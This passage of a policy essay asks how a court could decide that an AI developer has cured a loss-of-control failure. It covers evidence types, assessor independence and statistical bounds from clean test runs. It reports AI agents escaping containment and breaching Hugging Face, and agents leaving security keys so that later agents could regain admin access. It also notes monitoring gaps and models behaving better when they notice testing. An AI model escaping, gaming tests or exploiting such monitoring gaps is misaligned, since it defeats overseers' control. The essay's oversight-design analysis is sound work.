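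On 23 February 2004, the panel advised senior officials that the plant was fit to restart, but recommended an order to make sure the improvements lasted. The NRC allowed the restart in March. Its order required annual outside assessments for five years, covering safety culture, engineering, operations, and how the plant found and fixed its faults. The panel closed in May 2005, according to the NRC's *0350 Oversight Panel for 2005* (2005).

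### What prosecutors ask

US prosecutors use a similar approach when they decide whether to charge a company, how to settle a case and whether to require a monitor. They use the Justice Department's guidance, *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (updated in 2024), to assess whether a company's programme for preventing misconduct is well designed, whether the people running it have enough resources and power, and whether it works in practice.

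The guidance is mainly about crimes such as bribery and fraud, but its questions about root causes also suit an AI accident:

- What caused the misconduct, and was the problem systemic?
- Which controls failed?
- Did the company have earlier chances to detect the problem, and why did it miss them?
- What has it changed to prevent the same problem or a similar one?

Prosecutors also ask how the company tests its controls and whether it has audited the area where the misconduct happened. They consider the programme as it was at the time of the offence and as it is when they make their decision, so a company can get credit for repairs made after the offence.

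OpenAI would probably find the question about missed chances the hardest to answer. It has identified several of them, but "we did not understand the significance" describes the mistake without explaining it. A useful answer would explain what the staff knew, whom they could have asked, and what they thought would happen if they stopped the test.

The guidance doesn't specify how good the answers must be, so two prosecutors could reach different conclusions from the same evidence. An order for an AI developer should therefore turn the questions into specific tests, such as those in the table above.

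### When the model that failed is gone

The reactor that restarted in 2004 was the one that had corroded, with a new lid and other repairs. An AI developer may retire a failed model within months. On 25 July, twelve days after the attack ended, OpenAI stopped all use of the main model behind it. Wijk and colleagues could not run the model during their investigation, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either.

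Retiring a model does not cure the problem, because other models may behave the same way. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found security keys and code that earlier agents had left behind. They used these to regain administrator access to the package service, which shutting down only the main model would not have prevented.

A cure must therefore fix the developer's process, meaning how it trains, tests and monitors models and decides when to stop. This also fits the "durable remedy" the Supreme Court described in *Horne*, because a repair to a single model lasts only as long as that model.

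The process also has to work for more capable models. The Associated Press reported that California's complaint cites OpenAI's own research, which found that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers have also warned that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

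The developer should decide in advance which safeguards a model needs at each level of ability, and test them on every new model before giving it risky tools or network access. Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had not taken the first step by September. OpenAI's safety framework did not specify safeguards for models with critical cyber abilities, so the company was choosing them for its next model, Astra, after deciding that Astra might have such abilities.

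#### Can a developer prove anything about future models?

A developer could object that this asks for proof about systems that do not exist yet. The developer can't test a model it will train in 2028, and nobody can promise that today's monitors will catch that model's misbehavior. The NRC did not require FENOC to prove the safety of a reactor that had not been designed yet. If a court demanded such proof from an AI developer, oversight might never end.

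This is a good argument against demanding a guarantee, but a court can instead ask for evidence about the developer's process. It can check whether the developer tested each new model before giving it dangerous tools and held models back when tests went badly. The best evidence would be that, while a monitor was watching, the process had already handled a model more capable than the one that failed.

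Testers can also make today's agents more dangerous by giving them an administrator's password or a description of the monitoring system, then see whether the remaining safeguards stop them. If the safeguards hold only when the agents have no such help, the developer has little safety margin for a more capable successor. The test is still imperfect, because a future model might think of an attack that no tester has imagined.

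A court could deal with this remaining doubt by finding the problem cured only for models up to a certain level of ability, and requiring new tests before the developer uses anything more capable. But a fast-moving developer might pass that level within months and need approval again. If this happened often enough, it would become a permanent licensing system for one company, while its competitors needed no licence.

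A court should not keep an order in force just because future models might be more dangerous. Once the developer's process has worked on a more capable model and passed demanding tests, the court should treat the problem as cured. If every new generation of models needs outside approval, a legislature should require it of all frontier developers.

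## Checking that the cure is real

A judge who knows what would count as a cure still has to find out whether the developer has achieved it. Whether a safety control exists on paper, whether it is in operation, and whether it is effective are separate questions, and companies sometimes offer evidence on one as if it settled another.

A control exists on paper if the company has written a rule and made someone responsible for it, and documents can prove this. It operates if people and machines follow the rule day to day, and establishing that takes logs and interviews. It works if it prevents the harm it is meant to, which only a realistic test or a real emergency can show.

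OpenAI's rule is that staff should pause an activity unless they can quickly rule out a serious alert, but in October the company disclosed that false alarms had kept it from running urgent alerts around the clock for all activity. Only alerts about frontier training ran at all hours. Alerts about other activity were limited to working hours, and those about internal use of Codex, its coding agent, were off. The July attack began in an evaluation, so a similar escape on a Friday night could apparently go unreviewed by a human until Monday. OpenAI says it is working on a safeguard that would pause an activity automatically if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes.

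### What each kind of evidence can establish

| Evidence | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | The control exists on paper | Staff may ignore the rule or never have heard of it |
| Logs | The control operates, and how often | Some activity may be missing, and agents or staff may have altered the records |
| Interviews | Staff know the rule and follow it under pressure | People may give the answers their managers want |
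| Replayed incidents | The control recognises an attack that has already happened | Its designers know what they are looking for |
| Surprise tests | The control and the people behind it work together | Testers may not think of the attack that a real agent would try |
| Safety case | The separate pieces of evidence add up to a reason for confidence | The developer writes it, and one weak claim can undermine the rest |

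Logs are most useful when they show what a control missed. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reports an outside estimate that only about 75% to 94% of the internal agent traffic from OpenAI's more powerful models was eligible for monitoring in July. A developer in that position could truthfully say that it monitored its agents even though up to about a quarter of their activity went unread.

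Surprise tests are the best evidence that a control works because they also test the staff. If a monitor stages 60 escapes and the developer catches every one, the judge can be about 95% confident that the developer misses fewer than one in 20 escapes of that kind. This result doesn't cover other kinds of escape, and a real agent may do something the monitor never tried.

The developer shouldn't be able to prepare for the tests. In a pilot involving Google and AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The model itself is harder to surprise, because a capable model may notice that it is being tested and behave better than usual. The monitor should therefore also study what agents do during ordinary work.

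A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use, backed by evidence. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists safety cases among the company's new requirements. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests AI models for deception, is examining four claims about OpenAI's models that could form such an argument:

1. Training did not reward models for subversion, which means secretly working against the company.
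2. Demanding tests do not make them attempt it.
3. They have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

The third claim depends on the fourth, because a record with no known attempts at subversion means little if monitors can't detect subversive reasoning. The fourth claim has become harder to support. OpenAI's own evaluations found that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

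A safety case needs a critic who can see the evidence behind it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is a precedent. Anthropic had argued that the risk of sabotage by two of its Claude models was very low but not negligible. It gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts of its report, so METR could compare what the public would see with the full text.

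### OpenAI's tests of its own monitoring

OpenAI has published two encouraging results about the monitoring it expanded after July. In the first, the company ran its new monitors on the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident. According to Business Today, they alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI believes this would have given its staff time to step in, as quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

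The replay shows that the new monitors can quickly recognise this particular behaviour. This matters because a monitor that missed the company's most famous incident would be useless. OpenAI can also repeat the replay whenever it changes the software, to check that the change hasn't broken anything.

However, OpenAI ran the replay itself and has published no outside check of it. It also knew exactly what the agents had done, so the fix may work on new cases, but a good replay result doesn't prove it. The recorded agents couldn't react to being watched, and they ran on older models than the ones OpenAI trains now.

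Nor does a replay test what people do after an alert, which was the weak point on 27 June.

A replay doesn't measure false alarms either, so a monitor that flagged everything would pass. Suppose agents carry out a million tasks a day and one of them involves an escape. A monitor that catches 99% of escapes and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless tasks would produce about 1,000 false alarms for every real one. Staff will probably start ignoring the alarms or switch them off at night.

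OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, but OpenAI did not publish detection rates. A court could learn more from such tests if an independent monitor ran them. The monitor could mix recordings of real incidents with ordinary activity, change some details, and count both misses and false alarms. OpenAI has told California about more than 80 losses of control, so there should be plenty of material, although its engineers may already have used some of it to build the detection system.

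OpenAI's other result comes from a real escape in September, when a model in training exploited a network misconfiguration to reach the internet. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused its frontier reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which models learn from rewards, while it strengthened its containment.

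This is better evidence than the replay because nobody knew the escape was coming and the staff had to respond. But it is only one case, and a monitor that missed half of all escapes would have had an even chance of catching it. A company also can't announce escapes that nobody noticed. The case shows that OpenAI's containment failed again two months after the attack on Hugging Face, so a judge could reasonably conclude that the monitoring had improved but the isolation failure had not yet been cured.

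### The METR and Redwood Research review

METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring in a pilot between 21 July and 11 August 2026. The pilot was separate from the six-day investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the premises, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

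The researchers found several weaknesses that could have let agents avoid monitoring. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which the company could redact sensitive information. The pilot was not meant to make the monitoring system fully transparent to the public, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*.

In the monitoring review, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions. That is reasonable for a pilot, but it leaves readers unable to judge what is missing. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR could state that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from the exceptions it noted in the report.

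Neither organisation checked the repairs. On 22 October, METR relayed that OpenAI had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards. METR corrected this a week later, and OpenAI now says it has fixed most of the weaknesses and is still working on one. The correction was small and METR made it openly, but a judge who ended an oversight order on 23 October would have relied on an unfinished repair. The review also covered the system as of 21 July, before most of the expansion that OpenAI now cites as its cure.

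The team that investigated the Hugging Face attack had only two people and three weeks, so it had to leave much of its analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes the team as saying that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". A court that wants a thorough check should therefore set minimum requirements for staff and time as well as for access.

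### The assessors OpenAI appointed in November

In September 2026, six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making it binding. OpenAI said it had agreed under the Accord to independent assessments of its safety controls, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had already gone further on 12 September by promising independent evaluators "employee-like access".

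On 16 November, the day California filed its suit, the company announced agreements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| **Apollo Research** | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI and whether its safeguards would notice; six people for four months | OpenAI selects the staff it may speak to and can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
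| **METR** | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed; a second assessment, of monitoring, is not yet settled |
| **Transluce** | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended; six weeks, with a longer follow-up planned for 2027 | Only approved models, documents and researchers; no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
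| **Goodfire** | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

Apollo has published the most detail about its terms. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This could discourage the people a judge would most want to hear from. An engineer who thinks managers ignored a warning is unlikely to say so if OpenAI must hear about the conversation first.

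Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a finding, but it can't ask for redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. These are useful protections for a voluntary arrangement, a point also made on the blog thezvi in a post welcoming the choice of assessors.

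Critics say the programme falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that the scopes were narrow and that nobody could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI fired in October, called the promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back. He knows how such work is done because he was OpenAI's technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack, but he is also in a dispute with the company. Mother Jones made a similar case and disclosed that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.

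OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list. Its point about standards is fair, since the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, had also described a young field with few capable assessors and no settled technical standards. These limits explain why the programme is small, but not why an employee needs the company's involvement to talk to an assessor.

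The scope of the four assessments matters more to a release decision than the broken promise does. As thezvi pointed out, none of them is designed to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. All four could go well and we still wouldn't know whether staff would now stop a run like the one they let continue on 27 June.

### How a monitor differs from an assessor

| | Independent assessor | Monitor |
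|---|---|---|
| **Appointment** | The developer chooses | A court, prosecutor or regulator chooses or approves, often from candidates the company suggests |
| **Pay** | Often the developer, though some assessors take no fee | Usually the company, on terms set under the order |
| **Access** | Whatever the contract allows | Whatever the order requires |
| **Power to compel** | None | Little of its own, but it can report a refusal to someone who can punish it |
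| **Duty to report** | To the developer, and to the public if the contract allows | To the court, prosecutor or regulator |

A good assessor's work can still help a court. The monitor could check the assessor's methods, repeat a sample of the tests and ask about anything the contract put off limits. The Federal Reserve similarly used outside reviews of Wells Fargo but kept the final decision for itself.

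#### Conflicts of interest

An assessor has a reason to be lenient even if nobody pays it. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, but METR relies on companies for access to their models. A company can choose not to invite a harsh critic back. It may also control what the critic publishes. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol.

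A judge should know if a developer might later buy the firm vouching for it, even if the firm has already turned it down. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire refused, according to a report in The Information that thezvi cited. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence.

A monitor's financial interests can bias it in either direction. If it charges by the hour, it earns more when oversight continues, so it may keep finding more to check. It may also go easy on the company in the hope of getting other corporate work. The company pays the monitor but isn't an ordinary client, because the monitor's findings also serve the government. Veronica Root Martinez, a law professor at Duke University, examined this relationship in *The Monitor-"Client" Relationship* (2014).

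The order can reduce these problems with terms that the court can enforce. It can give the monitor a fixed budget, as the Justice Department's 2025 memorandum on monitors encourages, and require the monitor to disclose financial ties to the developer and its rivals. It can also ban the monitor from working for the developer for several years afterwards. OpenAI's protocols for assessors include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods too, but the public can't enforce OpenAI's contracts.

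Somebody should also check that the monitor is competent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who audits the AI auditors. It is a good question, though she runs a company that sells AI assessments and would benefit from formal accreditation. A former prosecutor may know how to interview a reluctant executive but not how to tell whether a log is complete, so a monitor for an AI developer probably needs to be a team with both skills.

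### Should monitors' reports be public?

Courts have considered this question in a long dispute over the bank HSBC. In 2012 the bank entered a deferred prosecution agreement with the US government after failing to stop drug traffickers from laundering money through it. The agreement required a monitor, who sent confidential reports to the government. John Gleeson, the federal judge handling the case, ordered the government to file one with the court. A customer with a complaint about his mortgage then asked to see it, and in 2016 Gleeson ordered the release of a redacted version.

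The government and HSBC both appealed, and in 2017 a federal appeals court in New York reversed the order. The public has a right to see documents that help a judge perform judicial duties. But the appeals court held that Gleeson had no general power to supervise how the bank carried out the agreement, so the report was not relevant to anything he had to decide. Journalists later sought the report under freedom-of-information law. In 2024 an appeals court in Washington sent that case back to the trial judge to examine more closely whether disclosure would cause foreseeable harm.

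The 2017 reasoning would favour publication in many AI cases. If a judge relies on the monitor's report to decide whether to end an injunction, the report is clearly relevant to the judge's work. California's courts have their own rules on sealing records, but the same argument could be made there. However, if an attorney general can end the oversight by contract, the report may never reach a judge. The two sides should therefore agree on the publication rules when they write the order.

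There are good reasons to keep some of a report secret. Employees may speak less freely if they expect their words to be published, and a list of unfixed weaknesses would help attackers. AI developers also train models on public text, so a detailed account of how agents could evade a monitoring system might teach future agents to do it.

Total secrecy also causes problems. In *Public Reporting of Monitorship Outcomes* (2023), Martinez argued that the public should learn more about how monitorships turn out. Without that information, people harmed by the original failure can't tell whether the company has changed, and other regulators can't learn which methods work. Legislators have started to accept partial disclosure. According to MINT Research, from 2028 an Illinois law, SB 315, will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance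 audits and publish summaries.

A monitor for an AI developer should write a full report for the court and the attorney general, and a public version at the same time. The public version should include the number and general type of tests, how often the safeguards failed, which repairs the monitor has verified, and any access the company refused. The monitor can withhold technical details of a weakness from the public version until it has confirmed the repair. The company may propose redactions, but the judge should settle disputes. The monitor should mark where material is missing from the public version and state whether the missing material affects the conclusions.

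### The minimum access for a release decision

Before a court ends oversight of an AI developer because the problem is cured, an independent monitor should have had:

- **Complete records.** These include logs of every risky run, every serious alert and what staff did about it. The monitor needs copies that neither the agents nor the company can alter.
- **The newest models.** The monitor must be able to test models that the company uses only internally, with the tools they normally have, and read their reasoning where it exists.
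- **Internal messages.** The monitor should be able to search messages about alerts, shutdowns and decisions to restart.
- **Confidential contact with any employee.** Staff must be able to approach the monitor without the company's permission or knowledge.
- **Surprise tests.** The monitor chooses the time and method, and only the few people needed to keep the test safe know about it in advance.
- **A second look at repairs.** The monitor repeats the test that exposed each weakness and tries variations on it.
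- **A direct line to the judge.** The monitor can report anything relevant, including what it could not examine.

Developers will object, with reason, that this exposes valuable secrets. The Straits Times noted that AI companies fear evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. In the METR and Redwood pilot, researchers read internal code on devices that stayed in the building. Similar rules could protect a developer's secrets without letting it decide what the monitor sees.

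If the developer refuses any of this access, the judge should normally keep the relevant part of the order in force. If the access is missing because the monitor ran out of time or money, the developer shouldn't face an indefinite delay. The judge should set a short deadline for finishing the work, then decide on the evidence available.

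## How long a clean record must be

Even a monitor with full access sees only a limited period, and a month without escapes may be luck. The judge therefore has to decide how long good results must last to count as sustained compliance. Most other fields use a round number of years.

### Periods in other fields

| Field | Required period | When it starts | Effect of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **US food, drug and device makers under consent decrees** | Usually at least five years of continuous compliance | When the court enters the decree, or when the company has met the conditions for resuming operations | The record is no longer continuous |
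| **Seattle's police** | Two years of sustained compliance | When the judge finds full compliance | The two years restart for the part that lapsed |
| **State and local governments under a 2021 US policy** | None, but a hearing within five years | When the decree begins | The hearing sets a plan for the remaining work |
| **US nuclear plants, original rule** | Four quarters for each serious inspection finding | The quarter in which inspectors presented the finding | Findings add up and bring closer oversight |
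| **US nuclear plants since 2023** | No minimum | Not applicable | The finding stays open until the plant passes a follow-up inspection |

The five-year period comes from decrees that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) negotiates. *Deconstructing the Consent Decree* (Weinman, Oyster and Band, 2020) reports that the government typically promises not to oppose release from a decree after five years of continuous compliance, but the company still has to ask the court. In *United States of America v. Med-Pharmex, Inc. et al*, a 2021 decree against a maker of animal drugs, the FDA itself judges whether the company has complied for 60 months. Weinman told MedTech Dive that a company has to pass every audit for five years, which can take "many, many more years".

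Some decrees require a much shorter clean record. One against a dairy let its operators seek release 18 months after their last violation, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *USA v. M Curti & Sons, et al* (2015). The case began in 1993 and the operators were still under the injunction in 2015, so a short period helps only if somebody seeks release.

Seattle's two-year compliance period also became much longer. It began in January 2018, when the judge found the police department in full compliance. A new union contract then dropped reforms to how officers could appeal discipline. In *United States of America v. City of Seattle* (2019), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington required the city to fix its disciplinary system and then sustain the fix for two years, but let the original period continue for everything else. In May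 2020, the city and the Justice Department claimed two years of compliance with the sustainment plan, according to the City of Seattle's *Consent Decree Timeline*, but the monitor presented a new plan the following February. Law360 reported that the decree ended in 2025, 13 years after it began.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Review of the Use of Monitors in Civil Settlement Agreements* (2021) observed that police decrees were often meant to achieve compliance within five years, but that the date tended to pass without a formal assessment. The five-year hearing was a response to this problem. The hearing gives the police department a chance to prove its progress, but the policy does not require a clean record of any particular length. It is unclear whether the hearing policy still has much effect, because in May 2025 the Justice Department criticised police decrees for imposing "years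 of micromanagement".

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gave the clearest reasons for its minimum period, which it dropped in March 2023. According to the NRC's *Technical Basis for Assessment* (2023), findings had stayed open for at least four quarters because some inspections happened only once a year, and because several open findings together could reveal a wider problem. A finding now closes as soon as the plant passes its follow-up inspection, which gives the operator a reason to prepare quickly. For the worst performers, the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026) warns that real improvement usually takes longer than several quarters, and it allows up to two years of extra oversight after the original findings close.

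None of these documents bases its period on data about how soon organisations fail again, though the old nuclear rule did match the inspection schedule. The five-year and two-year periods may still be sensible, since they are long enough for managers to change and enthusiasm to fade, but an AI regulator has no reason to copy the numbers.

A long clean record can also provide little evidence, because the amount of checking matters more than the number of years. A factory with a 45% chance of failing each annual audit still has a 5% chance of passing five in a row. Five clean audits can give the FDA stronger evidence than this example implies, because each audit may examine thousands of records.

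### What a clean record proves

Let p be the chance that an agent escapes in one test run. If the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without an escape is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record this long would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Medical researchers call this approximation the rule of three, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for side effects that nobody in a trial suffered. If 300 patients take a drug and none has a stroke, the bound on the risk of a stroke is about 1%. The exact formula gives almost the same answer. *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, uses it to calculate that 299 clean trials are enough for a bound of 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. The real rate could be far lower than the bound.

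Suppose a developer's agents used to escape in 2% of test runs, and the order requires a tenfold fall, to 0.2%. Since 3/1,500 is 0.2%, the developer needs about 1,500 clean runs, which takes 15 months at 100 runs a month. Showing only that the rate has fallen below 2% takes about 150 clean runs, or six weeks, so most of the 15 months is spent proving that the fall is tenfold.

The 12 months in the model clause would produce 1,200 runs at this pace and a bound of 0.25%, which falls slightly short of the target.

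The numbers rise if the monitoring is imperfect or an agent escapes:

| Result | Runs needed | Time at 100 runs a month |
|---|---|---|
| No escapes, and monitoring catches all of them | 1,500 | 15 months |
| No escapes seen, and monitoring catches 80% | 1,870 | 19 months |
| One escape, and monitoring catches all of them | 2,370 | 24 months |
| One escape seen, and monitoring catches 80% | 2,960 | 30 months |

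If monitoring catches only 80% of escapes, a true escape rate of 0.2% looks like 0.16%, and the developer needs 3/0.0016 clean runs, or about 1,870. This assumes that the monitoring misses escapes at random. If it always misses agents that know how to switch it off, no number of clean runs can show how often those agents escape. After one escape, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.74, which gives 2,370 runs for a 0.2% rate if monitoring catches every escape.

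A developer can fail this test even if its true escape rate is well below the target. At a true rate of 0.1%, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing 1,500 runs without an escape. For an 80% chance, it needs a true rate of about 0.015%. One escape is therefore weak evidence that the repairs failed, and the judge should ask for more runs before concluding that they did.

#### Restarting the clock

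A developer's fix after an escape may change nothing important. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that it is more cautious to keep the old record, count the failure, and assume the fix changed nothing than to restart the count. Many people would restart it because they presume that the flaw is fixed and the system is now a different one.

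In this example, their method, which keeps the old record, is stricter than a restart only when the escape comes early. After an escape at run 100, a restart requires 1,500 more runs, and keeping the old record requires 2,270. After an escape at run 1,400, a restart still requires 1,500, but keeping the old record requires only 970.

The order should set one passing rule before testing starts. If a developer can leave oversight after 1,500 clean runs, or continue to 2,370 runs if it has one escape, it gets two chances to pass. A developer whose true escape rate is exactly 0.2% would then have about a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

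#### Runs that resemble each other

The formula also assumes that the runs are statistically independent. Salako (2022) warns in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that ignoring even slight correlation between failures can lead to dangerously optimistic claims in the worst case.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a rough correction for correlated runs. If a developer tests in groups of m similar runs, and results within a group have correlation ρ, it should divide the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the 1,500 runs count as only about 790 independent runs, and the bound rises to roughly 0.38%.

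Agents that can communicate, as OpenAI's did before the attack on Hugging Face, are an extreme case. If a test includes hundreds of agents that can help each other, the monitor should count it as one run.

#### Very rare disasters

A target of 0.2% may be too weak. At 100 runs a month, a developer that only just met it would still have an escape about every five months. That may be tolerable if most escapes are harmless, but not if one could cause a disaster. Kaur calculates that a bound of one in 10,000 requires 29,956 clean trials, which would take 25 years at this pace. For very rare disasters, the judge therefore has to rely mainly on other evidence.

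### When the developer replaces the model

The calculation doesn't work if the developer keeps replacing its model. A model in use for four months gives 400 runs, and if all of them are clean, the bound is 0.75%, nearly four times the target. The count of clean runs then restarts at zero for the next model, so no model is in use long enough to show that it meets the target, even if it does.

The developer could do 375 runs a month, giving each model 1,500 runs in four months. This works only if the extra runs are realistic and differ from each other. Otherwise the developer needs other evidence, and every way of getting it depends on an assumption.

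#### Pooling runs across models

The monitor could combine the runs of successive models. Four models with 400 clean runs each would give 1,600 runs and a bound of about 0.19%, but that bound applies to the models' average escape rate. If the first three never escaped and the newest escaped in 0.7% of runs, there would still be about a 6% chance that all 1,600 runs were clean, and the judge would then release the developer because of models the developer no longer used.

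Pooling therefore assumes that each model is no more likely to escape than the last. This is doubtful for AI because a more capable model may find a way out that its predecessor missed. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), a paper on self-driving vehicles, argues for giving old evidence partial weight rather than keeping or discarding all of it, even when it is uncertain that the new conditions are no worse. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes similar reasoning for a system that replaces an older one. In a crude version of this approach, a judge who gave half weight to 1,200 runs of older models would have the equivalent of 1,000 runs and a bound of 0.3%.

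#### Counting near misses

In a near miss, an agent gets past some safeguards before another stops it. Near misses are more common than escapes, so they provide evidence sooner. Suppose there is one escape for every ten near misses. A target of 0.2% for escapes then corresponds to 2% for near misses, and about 150 runs without a near miss would be enough to support it.

This assumes that the one-in-ten ratio stays the same. A more capable model might turn half its near misses into escapes. Calculating the ratio as if the safeguards were independent is also risky. If two safeguards each fail in 4% of runs and their failures are independent, both fail in 0.16% of runs. But if the same trick defeats both, they could fail together in 4%, the upper limit that *R-BED* gives when nobody knows how the failures are related.

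Near misses can also help the monitor estimate how much it has yet to discover. If six kinds of near miss have each appeared once in 400 runs, a standard estimate of the chance that the next run will show a new kind is 6/400, or 1.5%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) tests upper bounds on this chance that stay valid even if the tester checks the results repeatedly and stops when they look good. Such a bound would be useful to a monitor who reports every month.

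Another approach is to split an escape into steps and test each one. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows that the result depends heavily on how much progress an agent keeps when it fails. In one example, a dangerous task has four steps, and an agent fails ten times out of ten at each. The target is 97.5% confidence that the chance of completing the task is at most 1%. This record is good enough for at least 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

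OpenAI's agents left notes, code and security keys for later agents, so the figure of 10 is probably the better guide to a similar case. The calculation also assumes that agents in real use are no better at each step than agents in the test, and the test results can't confirm that assumption.

#### Deliberate stress tests

Good stress tests can replace thousands of ordinary runs. Kaur, who works at the security firm APIsec's research lab, considers a test that finds a problem 90% of the time if there is one, and 10% of the time if the risk is acceptable. If a developer's system went through such tests, each one that produced no escape would divide the odds of "not cured" against "cured" by nine. A judge who initially put the chance of no cure at 50% would lower it to 10% after one such result, about 1.2% after two and about 0.1% after three. Three would therefore meet even the 1% threshold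 in the earlier example of weighing oversight's cost against the harm it prevents.

The test has to distinguish cured developers from uncured ones. If it would defeat 90% of uncured developers but also 85% of cured ones, five failed attacks in a row would be weaker evidence of a cure than one failed attack from the better test. The monitor can estimate the first figure by attacking a copy of the developer's old setup, but the second is harder to estimate because nobody has a developer known to be cured. The tests must also be independent. Kaur points out that if an expert tries a hundred attacks, adjusting each to the last, they count as one test.

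#### Using prior evidence

A judge may already have good reason to think that a repair worked, for example because engineers have shown that the test environment is no longer connected to the internet. Suppose the judge thinks it 80% likely that the repair ended escapes completely and 20% likely that it did nothing, leaving the escape rate at 2%. After 200 clean runs, or two months, the chance that the repair did nothing falls to about 0.4%.

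But this assumes the repair either fixed the problem completely or changed nothing. If a failed repair would still have cut the rate to 0.5%, the same 200 runs would leave about an 8% chance that the repair had failed. Prior evidence can shorten the wait a lot when the main worry is that nothing has changed, but less when it is that the developer has fixed only half the problem.

An order should therefore set a number of runs and stress tests as well as a number of months. The months still matter because some parts of a cure can't be rushed. If each model lasts four months, a 12-month period lets the monitor watch the developer handle about three of them, including the decisions it makes when a safety check could delay a launch.

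### Why incident counts can mislead

Better detection can make a safer developer look worse. Suppose a developer has 50 escapes in the first year and notices 20% of them, so it reports 10. The next year it has 20 escapes and notices 90% of them, so it reports 18. Its reports rise by 80% even though its escapes fall by 60%. A developer that reports 80 losses of control may have worse safeguards than a rival that reports five, or it may just be looking harder for them.

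The monitor can correct for this by staging escapes, measuring the share the developer notices, and dividing the number of reports by that share. In this example, 10/0.2 gives 50 escapes and 18/0.9 gives 20. The correction works only if the staged escapes are about as hard to notice as the real ones.

Drug regulators face a similar problem because doctors and patients don't report every side effect. Regulatory guidance advises against using the rate of voluntary reports to estimate how common a side effect is, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

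A record with no reported problems is reassuring only if someone was in a position to notice them. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a city survey in which nobody reports a burglary. If 99% of residents answered, burglary is probably rare, but if only 10% did, the result is much weaker evidence. A clean record is similarly weak evidence when a developer monitors only a tenth of its agents' activity. The order should therefore measure the record in monitored runs, so that months without monitoring don't count.

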